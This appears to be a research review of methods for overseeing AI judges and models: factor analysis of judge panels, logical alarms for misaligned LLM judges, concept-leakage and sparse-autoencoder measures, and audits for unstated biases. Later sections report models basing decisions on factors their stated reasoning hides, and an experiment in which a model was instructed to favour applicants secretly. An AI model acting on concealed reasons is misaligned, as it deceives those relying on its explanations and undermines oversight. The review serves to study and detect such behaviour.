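By default, CARE-SVD treats the strongest shared factor as quality. Zhao and colleagues checked this by treating each factor in turn as quality on the four scoring datasets where CARE-SVD found more than one factor. The strongest factor gave the smallest error on all four. On UltraFeedback, for example, its error was 0.62, compared with 0.78 for the next best factor.

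The rule fails when the bias affects the scores more than quality does. In one simulation, each answer had 36 scores, of which 9 depended only on quality, 24 only on a bias, and 3 on both. As the bias grew, the accuracy of both CARE-SVD and averaging fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but the researchers used information that an overseer might not have. They told it which scores belonged in which group, and used some labelled answers to decide which hidden variable was quality.

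Zhao and colleagues propose two alternatives to the default rule. The first is to have people rate a small sample of answers and choose the factor that agrees best with their ratings. This is the better remedy, though it fails if people also prefer long answers. The second is to choose the factor on which many competent judges have similar loadings, on the grounds that a bias usually affects only a few judges, so it wouldn't help against a preference that most of them share.

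Another experiment shows how a deliberately biased judge can help. Zhao and colleagues combined ten language models with two people and two simple programs, one of which rewarded long answers. CARE-SVD found a second factor on which that program had a loading of 0.74 and one small language model had a loading of 0.60. Everyone else's loading was much lower, so the program identified the factor as length. (An overseer who suspects no particular bias could instead use an automated search for a judge's preferences.)

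The four highest loadings on the first factor, which Zhao and colleagues call quality, belong to language models and range from 0.66 to 0.80, while both human raters have loadings of about 0.34. Noise in individual ratings could explain the low human loadings. But the factor may also reflect something that the stronger language models share and people don't, such as a preference for a particular style.

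### Alarms from pure logic

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) draws conclusions from disagreement without assuming anything about hidden variables or distributions. Suppose two judges disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no items. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those items, so they make at least 30 mistakes between them. At least one judge makes 15 or more, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate.

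The general version handles more than two possible answers and sets a minimum accuracy for each. Suppose the judges compare pairs of texts and answer "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". The overseer wants every judge to be right on at least half the items of each type. The alarm works as follows:

1. List every possible number of As, Bs and ties in the unknown answer key. For 25 items there are 351 possibilities.
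2. For each possibility, consider how many of the true As a judge could have called A, B or a tie, and do the same for the true Bs and ties. These whole numbers can't be negative, and they must add up to the totals in the supposed key and to the number of times the judge gave each answer.
3. Check whether any such numbers would let every judge meet the standard. If none would for any possible key, raise the alarm.

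This is a linear programming problem, because the conditions are linear equations and inequalities. The alarm gives no false positives, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The true answer key is among the possibilities, so if all the judges meet the standard, the search will find at least one solution. This assumes that every item has a correct answer. If some items have none, the alarm may be due to a fault in the test rather than in the judges.

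Corrada-Emmanuel applied the method to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The benchmark's creators answered A 5 times, B 10 times and tie 10 times. GPT-4 answered A 4 times, B 18 times and tie 3 times. He reports that the alarm would sound for any required accuracy above 46%.

The counts don't support this figure. Suppose the true key for the 25 items had 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties. GPT-4 could have been right on 4, 15 and 3 of them, and the creators on 5, 10 and 4. Both would be right on at least two thirds of the items of every type, and these numbers also fit the record of which items they disagreed on. No key allows both to be right on more than two thirds of every type. GPT-4 answered A only 4 times and tie only 3 times, and the creators answered B only 10 times, so a higher accuracy would limit the key to 5 As, 14 Bs and 4 ties, which is 2 items short. The alarm should therefore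 sound only if the overseer requires more than two thirds.

Human experts had also judged these comparisons. By their majority view, GPT-4 was right on only one of seven ties, and the creators were right on only one of four As. An overseer who required 50% accuracy on each answer would have received no alarm, even though both graders fell well short.

Shared errors make the alarm less sensitive. Two judges who are each 85% accurate on yes-or-no items, with independent errors, disagree on about 25% of items. From this an overseer can conclude that they aren't both more than 87% accurate. If their errors correlate at 0.56, they disagree on only 11% of items, and the limit rises to 94%. If they make exactly the same errors, they never disagree, and the overseer can't rule out that both are perfect. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the method can't detect judges who agree on a wrong answer,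 but notes that an overseer can include a proposed answer key as an extra judge. If the alarm then sounds, either the key or one of the judges is wrong.

### Testing judges on questions with known answers

Unanimous errors can be detected on questions with known answers. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use such questions to measure how much models' mistakes overlap. They tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology.

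Two models may fail the same question simply because it is hard. Kuai and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each model is to fail a question, given how many other models fail it. Their first measure, the behavioral entanglement index, is

BEI = (1/T) Σₜ aₜ(YᵢₜYⱼₜ − pᵢₜpⱼₜ)

T is the number of questions, and aₜ is the share of other models that got question t right. Yᵢₜ is 1 if model i got it wrong and 0 otherwise, and pᵢₜ is the estimated probability of that error. Suppose models i and j each had an estimated 10% chance of failing a question that 90% of the others got right. If both fail, the question adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.89, to the sum. Shared failures on hard questions add much less.

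The second measure, cumulative information gain, counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It adjusts for how popular each wrong answer is among the other models and gives more weight to matches that are unlikely to arise by chance.

Kuai and colleagues then asked three of the models to judge answers to 1,000 different questions in law and business. A judge's approval of a model's answers tended to be less reliable when the two models' errors overlapped more. The rank correlation was 0.508 for the first measure and 0.520 for the second. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.441 and 0.457. For the first measure, the mathematics correlation depends on how much weight easy questions get. With no extra weight it falls to 0.032, and with weights of aₜ² it is 0.275, which is not statistically significant.

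The correlations may also partly reflect how good the judged models are. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model they come from. Then 96% of the answers it accepts from a model that is right 90% of the time will be correct, compared with only 75% for a model that is right half the time. The judge would seem to favour the weaker model even though it treats both alike. Weaker models also fail more often, so they have more chances to share failures with the judge. The ordinary correlation between two models' errors, which is less affected by how often they fail, had almost no relation to the judges' reliability (0.063).

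An average correlation can also hide which judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation across the panel can fall even as the panel's majority verdicts become less reliable. An overseer should therefore check the correlation for each pair of judges as well as the average.

Knowing which judges share errors hasn't yet helped much in combining their votes. Kuai and colleagues tried this with their three judges on 500 new questions. Majority voting was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting judges by their accuracy on earlier questions raised this to 88.1%. Also reducing the weight of judges with overlapping errors raised it to 88.2%.

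## How can one test whether a concept set accounts for a model's decisions?

Suppose the overseer of the essay-marking model adds vocabulary to the list of spelling, structure and use of evidence, then runs a tetrad test on the four concept scores. The scores might fit a single hidden variable, such as the pupil's ability, or they might need a second. Either result would describe the pupils and their essays, and it would be the same if the model assigned marks at random. The test can show what the model relies on only if the constraint includes the model's own outputs.

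A model's outputs can correlate with concepts that don't affect its decisions, so checking correlations isn't enough. If able pupils are good at both spelling and structure, a model that marks essays only on spelling will still tend to give well-structured essays higher marks. But among essays with equally good spelling, its marks won't depend on structure.

The same problem arises inside a model. Its activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a concept from them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the concept. For example, activations that predict when a model will refuse a request may have no influence on refusal, because another concept, computed earlier, could cause both. To test for influence, researchers have to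 change the activations and see whether the refusals change.

### What the concepts leave over

In the school example, pupils of equal ability got different results partly through luck, but luck plays no part when a model always gives the same essay the same marks. (If the model chooses its words partly at random, the overseer can average its marks over many runs.) So if two essays have the same concept scores but different marks, either the model relies on an omitted factor or the overseer has scored the concepts inaccurately. An overseer who predicts marks from concept scores with an equation, instead of comparing essays with identical scores, may also have chosen the wrong kind of equation, such as a straight line where the marks level off.

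Almost any model would fail this test if the overseer applied it strictly to one mark, since marks probably depend slightly on thousands of wording details. A leftover correlation between two marks is more informative because it points to something that affects both. Looking for such correlations is the psychologists' test of local independence, with the overseer's concepts in place of the hidden trait.

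Suppose the marks for argument and originality each depend on structure with strength 0.6 and on length with strength 0.5. Structure and length are unrelated, all variables are standardized, and the rest of each mark comes from properties that affect only that mark. The two marks then correlate at 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61. Holding structure fixed removes 0.36 from their covariance, leaving 0.25, and 0.36 from the variance of each mark, leaving 0.64. An overseer whose list contains structure but not length would therefore see the marks correlate at 0.25/0.64, or 0.39, among essays with equally good structure.

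Now suppose that length has no effect, but that the overseer's scores for structure have a reliability of 0.8. This means that 80% of their variance reflects structure and the rest is random scoring error. The marks correlate at 0.36, and each mark correlates with the scores at 0.6 × √0.8, or 0.54. Holding the scores fixed removes only 0.54², or about 0.29, so the leftover correlation is

(0.36 − 0.288)/(1 − 0.288) = 0.10

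A correlation remains even though the concept set is complete. The overseer would have an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant with about 770 essays, and would almost certainly do so with several thousand.

Without an omitted factor, scoring error could produce a leftover correlation of 0.39 only if the scores' reliability were as low as 0.36/0.61, or 0.59. If the overseer knows that the scores are more reliable than that, scoring error can't be the whole explanation.

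### Scoring each concept twice

A tetrad can separate scoring error from an omitted factor if two people score structure independently. Call their scores S₁ and S₂, and the two marks M₁ and M₂. If structure is all that connects the four, then

r(S₁,S₂) × r(M₁,M₂) = r(S₁,M₁) × r(S₂,M₂)

With a reliability of 0.8 and no effect of length, the left side is 0.8 × 0.36 and the right side is 0.54 × 0.54, and both are about 0.29. Random scoring error no longer causes an alarm, because it lowers both sides equally. If length affects the marks as before, the left side rises to 0.8 × 0.61, or 0.488, while the right side doesn't change.

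The same idea extends to a list of ten concepts. The overseer puts one person's ten scores and the argument mark in one group, and the other person's ten scores and the originality mark in the other. The trek-separation theorem of Sullivant and colleagues implies that the matrix of covariances between the groups has rank 10 if the ten concepts account for everything the marks share. An omitted factor that affects both marks normally raises the rank to 11.

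Like other tetrad and rank tests, these tests assume linear relationships and raise a false alarm if the two scorers make the same mistakes, for instance by treating neat headings as good structure. One mark could also influence the other if the model gives both in the same response, but the overseer can prevent this by asking for each mark in a separate conversation.

A limited search found no published tetrad or rank test on an AI model's concept scores or internal features, only general methods such as *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*. The closest work is CARE, which looks for low rank in the scores of AI judges but doesn't use a list of concepts. Researchers who use concept lists have mostly measured information instead of testing covariances.

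### Models that decide by way of concepts

Much of this research concerns concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues put into their standard form in 2020. In these models, an encoder estimates from the input how likely each listed concept is to be present, and a head computes a decision from those estimates. A model for identifying birds might estimate wing colour and beak shape, then use only these to predict the species. If the wing colour estimate is wrong, a person can correct it and rerun the head, a procedure researchers call an intervention.

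The design of such a model doesn't guarantee that the concept set accounts for its decisions, because the estimates are usually decimals, which can contain information about other things. Suppose the essay-marking model gives well-structured essays a 0.9 probability of good structure if they are long and 0.8 if they are short. Both count as "well structured", but the head can use the difference to tell long essays from short ones. Researchers call this leakage.

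Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the correct answer, c is the true values of the concepts and ĉ is the model's estimates of them. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The formula gives the amount by which the estimates reduce uncertainty about the correct answer once the true concept values are known. If half of the well-structured essays deserve to pass, and these are exactly the long ones, then knowing that an essay is well structured leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The decimals remove all of it, so the leakage among those essays is 1 bit.

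To estimate the two entropies, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from both c and ĉ. They compare the probabilities that the classifiers assign to the correct answers in new cases. In simulations with 30 levels of leakage, the estimates followed the true trend in nearly every set-up. Some were negative, which the true quantity can't be, and this happened often with random forests. The researchers checked only whether the estimates moved in the right direction, so their results don't show that any particular estimate is accurate.

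### Information about the task or about the model?

A related property is completeness, which a concept set C has when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, where X is the input and Y is the correct answer. This means that once you know the concepts, the rest of the input barely helps you predict the correct answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that most concept-based models implicitly assume completeness.

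Both measures can detect an omitted factor only if it helps to predict the correct answer, but an overseer most needs to know what drives the model's decisions. Suppose the model favours essays that mention cats, and mentioning cats has nothing to do with an essay's quality. Then the preference doesn't help to predict the correct mark, so I(y; ĉ | c) is zero however strong the preference is.

The overseer can instead replace the correct answer with the model's own decision, D. If the model has no randomness, the input determines the decision, so I(D; X | C) reduces to H(D | C), the uncertainty about the decision once the concepts are known. If the model gives 90% of the essays with each combination of concept scores the same mark, pass or fail, H(D | C) is 0.47 bits. But H(D | C) also counts the model's mistakes in judging the concepts. A model that sometimes misjudges structure will give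 different marks to equally well-structured essays, even if it bases its marks only on its estimate of structure.

### What raises a leakage score

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of leakage caused by a missing concept. A model recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode this information in its estimate of the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the head receives.

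They measure leakage one concept at a time. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

The score is positive when the model's estimate of a concept is more informative about the correct answer than the concept itself is. A similar score measures how much more information the estimates contain about one another than the true concepts do. Errors can hide leakage from the formula, because an estimate that contains less information about its own concept and more about something else could still score zero.

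Parisini and colleagues checked the scores against a cruder sign of leakage. They replaced all of a model's estimates with the true concept values, then measured how much less accurate the model was than a head trained separately on the true values. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the average CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. They then removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and trained models with weak, medium and strong pressure to estimate the remaining concepts accurately. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

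This is the most direct evidence that leakage can indicate a missing concept, but the missing concepts were important. Without them, even a classifier given the true values of the remaining concepts lost at least 16 percentage points of accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the scores would reveal the omission of a less important concept. The scores also stayed above zero for models with complete concept lists, so an overseer needs a comparison to know how much leakage is too much.

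Leakage scores also rise when the model's head has the wrong functional form. Parisini and colleagues kept every concept but used a head that could only add up the concepts, on a task that needed more complicated rules, and leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. They point out that one can't tell from the scores whether this or a missing concept is the cause. Their remedy is to train several classifiers on the true concept values, starting with a simple one and moving to more flexible ones. If even the most flexible classifier does badly, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. An overseer could run the same test with classifiers trained to predict the model's decisions instead of the correct answers.

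The remaining possibility is that the concepts are badly measured, which is common because expert labels are expensive. Developers increasingly use vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, to label the concepts instead. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that these labels can differ considerably from those of experts, depending on the task. They also found that models can give correct answers while estimating the concepts badly, so a high score on the task is weak evidence that the concepts are estimated well. If the labels in c are wrong, a model that estimates the concept correctly will appear to leak, because its estimates predict the answer better than the labels do.

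### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage* argues that leakage is often worth having. Its main test uses photographs of 200 bird species, with 22 concepts instead of the usual 112. A model restricted to those concepts identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model whose head also received 500 unlabelled numbers computed from the photograph identified 73.3%.

The paper calls leakage benign if the leaked information makes up for what the listed concepts lack, and if information about each listed concept stays in a separate part of the representation, where a person can correct it. To encourage this, the paper's training method penalizes wrong answers given after all the listed concepts have been set to their true values.

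The model with 500 extra numbers was as interpretable as the restricted one by the usual measures. It estimated the concepts almost equally well, and it responded to corrections. The two models' heads also gave their largest weights to similar inputs. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the models shared 4.3 on average, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two restricted models trained from different random starting points.

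The paper concludes that it is unclear in what sense leakage makes a model less interpretable. An overseer should find the same results worrying, because the extra numbers raised accuracy by 26 points and none of these checks revealed their effect. Looking at the five largest weights is a poor way to find an influence spread over 500 smaller ones.

Accuracy did reveal the leak, because with enough concepts corrected, the leaky model was more accurate than the restricted model with all of them corrected. A model that uses only the listed concepts can't be more accurate than the best possible rule based on their true values, so any model that beats this limit must be using something else. But a model below the limit may also be using something else. For example, a preference for essays about cats would lower the model's accuracy, keeping it below the limit.

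### When researchers know what is missing

With real data, researchers rarely know whether a concept list is complete. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by generating pictures of robots whose type depends on known body parts. In the main experiment, the concept list named only six of the ten foot shapes. The other four appeared on 40% of the test robots, and for those robots every foot concept on the list was false.

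Even with every listed concept corrected, the standard bottleneck model was right about only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others. When the list described foot shape properly, the model was right about 91% of these robots and 93% of the others. An overseer could see the 15-point gap only by thinking to group the robots by foot shape.

The researchers also tried three designs that let information from the picture reach the decision by other routes. With the incomplete list and perfect corrections, none of them beat an ordinary network, which was right 88% of the time. In one design, a probe could read the missing foot shape from the model's internal representation with 99% accuracy. But a second probe, trained only on familiar foot shapes, was between 30% and 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, so the representation held the information in a form the model had not learned to use.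 As Joshi and colleagues warn, the first probe's success was not evidence that the model relied on foot shape.

Another of their experiments suggests a test that doesn't require the true concept values. The researchers rounded each of a model's concept estimates to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the answers, so a head that used only the answers would make the same decisions. On AI-generated concept lists, accuracy fell about as much as when the researchers inserted the true values. For one such list, inserting the true values reduced the standard model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. The researchers conclude that the models relied on leaked information. Rounding also removes the difference between a confident yes and a doubtful one, which could explain some of the fall without leakage. Even so, an overseer of a bottleneck model could run this check in minutes.

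The robots also show why average reliability can mislead. A language model and a simulated expert each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections gave the standard model 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, but the language model's gave it only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly across concepts, while the language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. An overseer who corrects for scoring error should therefore estimate reliability separately for each concept.

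### Leaving room for what is missing

Some designers assume the concept list is incomplete and add a residual, a set of unnamed variables that the model can use for whatever the concepts leave out. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also model how the residual variables relate to the concepts. For each input, their model estimates a joint normal distribution over both, with a covariance for every pair of variables.

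When a person corrects the concepts, the model updates its expectation for the residual variables to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

Here μ_r and μ_c are the original expectations for the residual variables and the concepts, z_c contains the corrected concept values, Σ_cc contains the covariances among the concepts, and Σ_rc contains the covariances between the residual variables and the concepts. For example, if there is one concept with a variance of 1 and one residual variable, and their covariance is 0.5, raising the concept by 2 raises the expected value of the residual variable by 1.

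The table gives the percentage of correct answers before any corrections, for the birds and for a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The last row is for a simple linear classifier that received the true concept values.

| | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without residual variables | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
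| With 20 residual variables | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Linear classifier, true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

The residual variables added less than one percentage point of accuracy when the concept list was complete, but 19 points for birds and 23 for animals when it was short. Marcou and colleagues present this as an improvement in accuracy, but an overseer could also use it to test whether a concept list is complete. To test an existing model, the overseer would train two imitations to predict its decisions, one using only the listed concepts and one that also has residual variables. If the imitation with residual variables matches the model's decisions much better, the concepts probably don't account for those decisions.

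For the animals, the model with residual variables also beat the linear classifier by more than 15 points, even though the classifier had the true concept values. This is good evidence that the model used information outside the nine concepts, but not quite proof, because a more flexible classifier might have done better with the same nine.

A model's response to corrections would be a less dependable test. A version with 500 residual variables and no penalty for wrong answers after correction was about equally accurate however many concepts the researchers corrected, which is a reason for suspicion. With the penalty, the model responded strongly to corrections, although it had just as many residual variables. A model can therefore respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on something nobody has named.

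The covariances in this model represent its uncertainty about a single picture, whereas a tetrad or rank test needs covariances across many cases. Marcou and colleagues note that a concept and a residual variable can rise and fall together from one picture to the next while having little covariance within any one picture. They suggest that the learned covariances could help discover missing concepts, but leave this to future work.

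### Concept lists learned from activations

Instead of writing a list of concepts, researchers can learn one from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder does this by describing each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list, often called a dictionary. If x is the activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder computes

Sae(x) = W_dec σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc) + b_dec

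The matrix W_enc and the function σ determine how strongly each pattern is present, and σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The matrix W_dec holds the patterns themselves, and the vectors b_enc and b_dec are constants. Training makes the squared difference between x and Sae(x) small while keeping few patterns active at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each pattern and try to name it, for example "mentions a dog". The strengths serve as concept scores.

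The reconstruction always leaves an error, x − Sae(x), known as dark matter, which does not necessarily measure what the list leaves out. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in three language models that have since been superseded, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used linear regression to predict the error from the activations, fitting it on 150,000 sets of activations and testing it on another 97,000.

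Their headline result is that the activations linearly predict over 90% of the error's norm, or overall size. Across all the autoencoders they tested, the regression explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared norm. It explained less of the variance in the error itself, which also has a direction, at between 15% and 72%.

The error must be somewhat predictable, because the activations determine the reconstruction and therefore the error. But such a simple rule predicts it surprisingly well, which suggests that the error contains large, regular parts of the activations that the autoencoder has failed to learn. Larger autoencoders also tended to have large errors on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

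Engels and colleagues then separated the linearly predictable part of the error from the rest. They argue that the predictable part contains more patterns that a larger autoencoder could learn, partly because new autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part did worse, though the difference was modest. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that these autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for those trained on the predictable part. They also caution that predicting an error doesn't identify any missing concept.

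A larger dictionary reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance with the formula 0.186 + 2.708w^(−0.317), where w is the number of patterns. This gives about 31% for 16,000 patterns and 22% for a million. If the formula holds beyond the sizes tested, nearly 19% would remain unexplained however large the dictionary grew. Some of the remainder may come from the method rather than a missing concept. For example, an autoencoder built from straight directions needs many of them to approximate a curved representation.

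### Unexplained shares of different things

Shi and colleagues warn that published figures for dark matter measure different quantities. The table adapts their comparison and shows the part that remained unexplained in each case.

| What researchers measured | Model | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% |
| Variance of activations | Gemma 2 9B | 19%, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary |
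| Influence along paths through a diagram of the computation | An 18-layer language model | 39% |
| Prompts for which researchers found the explanation satisfying | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About three quarters |

These figures don't establish that one model is better understood than another, because the unexplained variance can be low or high when a quarter of prompts have a satisfying explanation.

The share of variance a concept set explains is a poor guide to whether it accounts for a model's decisions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a language model's internal representation of a concept into two parts. One part consisted of patterns closely tied to words the model might produce, and it contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the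 model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the other part, which contained over 90% of the variance, did this in only 5% of trials. An autoencoder could therefore explain nearly all the variance and still miss what determines a decision, or leave much of the variance unexplained without missing anything that matters to the decision.

Learned concepts can also be measured badly, and the errors are sometimes systematic. In Gemma 2 2B, one pattern appears to represent words that begin with S, but it is inactive for the word "short". A different pattern, specific to "short", contains the first-letter information instead. This is called absorption, and it happens because the training objective favors using one active pattern over two. An overseer who relied on the first pattern would see the model correctly name the first letter of "short" for no apparent reason, and might suspect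 that the concept set omitted a factor when another concept in the set contained the information.

Researchers can test how the autoencoder's error affects the model's decisions by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction and letting the model continue. Engels and colleagues did this and found that both parts of the error made the model worse at predicting text, each roughly in proportion to its size. The overseer of the essay-marking model could have it mark every essay twice, once normally and once with the reconstruction. The change in each mark would show how much that mark depends on what the dictionary leaves out. If the changes in the argument and originality marks rise and fall together across essays, the two marks probably depend on some of the same missing information. But a reconstruction can also disturb a model by giving it activations unlike any it normally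 produces, so the overseer should compare the changes with those caused by other alterations of the same size.

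## After an alarm, how can the missing factor be named and confirmed?

Suppose the marks for argument and originality correlate at 0.39 among essays with equally good structure, and the overseer has ruled out scoring error. The two marks then share a factor that isn't on the list of concepts. The overseer can estimate how much of this factor each essay has from how far both marks exceed what the essay's structure predicts, but these estimates don't show what the factor is. Someone has to propose what it is, then change that property in some essays to see whether the marks change.

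### Naming a variable by its neighbours

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published CausalBridge, a method for proposing names for hidden variables. It finds the variables with RLCD, the rank-based search described earlier, and bases each proposed name on the variable's position among variables whose names are known.

CausalBridge turns each known name into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with related meanings. These embeddings serve as fixed anchors. For each unnamed variable, the method searches for an embedding that fits the diagram. The embedding should follow from those of the variable's causes, resemble those of variables it strongly depends on, and be unrelated to those of variables it is independent of. A language model then writes a name based on the embedding and the names of the variable's neighbours.

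One test used recordings from a car's internal network in which half of the measured sensors had no label. In the diagram, vertical acceleration affected an unlabelled signal, which affected the rate at which the car's nose tips up and down. CausalBridge correctly labelled the signal "longitudinal acceleration". Two rival methods labelled it "pitch rate" and "front left wheel speed".

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalBridge on five questionnaires and three robotics scenarios (simulated arms, real arms and the car), hiding 20% to 90% of the names. Only the questionnaires had hidden variables, which were the traits that the questions measure. The table gives the percentage of these traits that each method named correctly, by three standards. "Best rival" is the best score in each column among five other methods.

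| Share of names hidden | 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match is the true name: CausalBridge | 54.0 | 48.6 | 38.6 | 24.0 |
| Closest match is the true name: best rival | 36.9 | 31.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| AI judge picks the true name from five: CausalBridge | 53.1 | 51.1 | 44.1 | 25.4 |
| AI judge picks the true name from five: best rival | 50.2 | 42.4 | 31.9 | 20.4 |
| Same, rejecting copied questions: CausalBridge | 44.6 | 42.6 | 39.0 | 21.7 |
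| Same, rejecting copied questions: best rival | 50.2 | 42.4 | 31.9 | 20.4 |

CausalBridge usually did best, but a rival beat it by the strictest standard when only 20% of the names were missing. With 90% missing, neither method did much better than guessing, which would satisfy the judge 20% of the time. The comparison is also not quite equal, because CausalBridge named groups of questions it had found itself, while the rivals named groups from an ordinary factor analysis.

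The names could reflect human bias because they depend on the embeddings, the language model and training on other questionnaires, as well as on the causal diagram. Zhang and colleagues suggest that causal structure may be the only source of information free of human bias, and that may be true of the diagram itself.

CausalBridge's developers have not tried it on the features inside a neural network, though they list this among the uses that motivate it. Naming the hidden factor is also harder for an overseer than for someone analyzing a questionnaire. Questions about trembling and breathing difficulty describe effects of anxiety, so their wording suggests the name. If length drives the marks for "argument" and "originality", their wording has no such connection to the cause. Because CausalBridge assumes that causally linked variables have related meanings, it would probably call the cause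 of those two marks something like "depth of thought".

### Guessing first and testing afterwards

An overseer can also skip the alarm and start with guesses. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this for models that explain their reasoning before deciding. They were looking for properties that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. Their procedure has five steps:

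1. Sort the inputs into ten clusters and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the tested model's decisions, and proposes concepts that might matter.
2. For each concept, have another model write two versions of an input, one with more of the concept and one with less. These are called counterfactual edits. A further model rejects concepts whose edits change other things too.
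3. Drop any concept that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
4. Show the tested model both versions of about 200 inputs, and double the number at each later stage.
5. Look at the pairs where the decision changed. Drop the concept if the model cites it in more than 30% of these responses, and otherwise test whether the changes favour one version.

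The last step uses McNemar's test. Models choose their words partly at random, so some decisions will differ between the two versions even if the concept has no effect. In that case, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other. Suppose that out of 1,000 essays, 60 pass only in the longer version and 20 pass only in the shorter one. The difference of 40 has a standard error of √80, or about 8.9, so it is 4.5 standard errors from zero. The effect size is 40 out of 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

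Testing many concepts produces false alarms, so the researchers divide the 5% significance level by the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, a result must be about 3.5 standard errors from zero. They can stop early if the evidence is overwhelming, but after a quarter of the inputs the threshold is 7 standard errors. They also drop a concept once its simulated chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Early stopping reduced the cost by about a third.

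They tested seven models, all since superseded: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The table shows how many of the seven had each kind of unstated bias.

| Task | Inputs | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to interview | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Fluency in Spanish (1) |
| Approving loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2) |
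| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

Earlier researchers, working by hand with the same résumés, had found the gender and race biases in hiring. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. Neither explanation gave ethnicity as a reason.

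The 52 findings across all tasks and models had effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Many overlap, since changing a first name and changing a pronoun count as separate tests of gender. For a third of the findings, the reported 95% confidence interval includes zero, but the intervals are too wide because the researchers used a formula for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing.

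### Would it find something nobody expected?

The researchers planted 40 secret biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The procedure detected 34 of them and identified the right direction for each. It also correctly filtered out all 40 biases that they told the model to state openly. But they took the planted concepts from the procedure's own list of proposals, so the test doesn't show how often the proposer would miss a bias.

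The proposer also has instructions to look for protected attributes, such as gender and race. Rediscovering those biases is good evidence that the edits and the statistics work, but weak evidence that the proposer can suggest biases it wasn't told to look for. Finding biases involving Spanish fluency and formal tone is better evidence of that ability. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't detect a bias that the proposer doesn't suggest.

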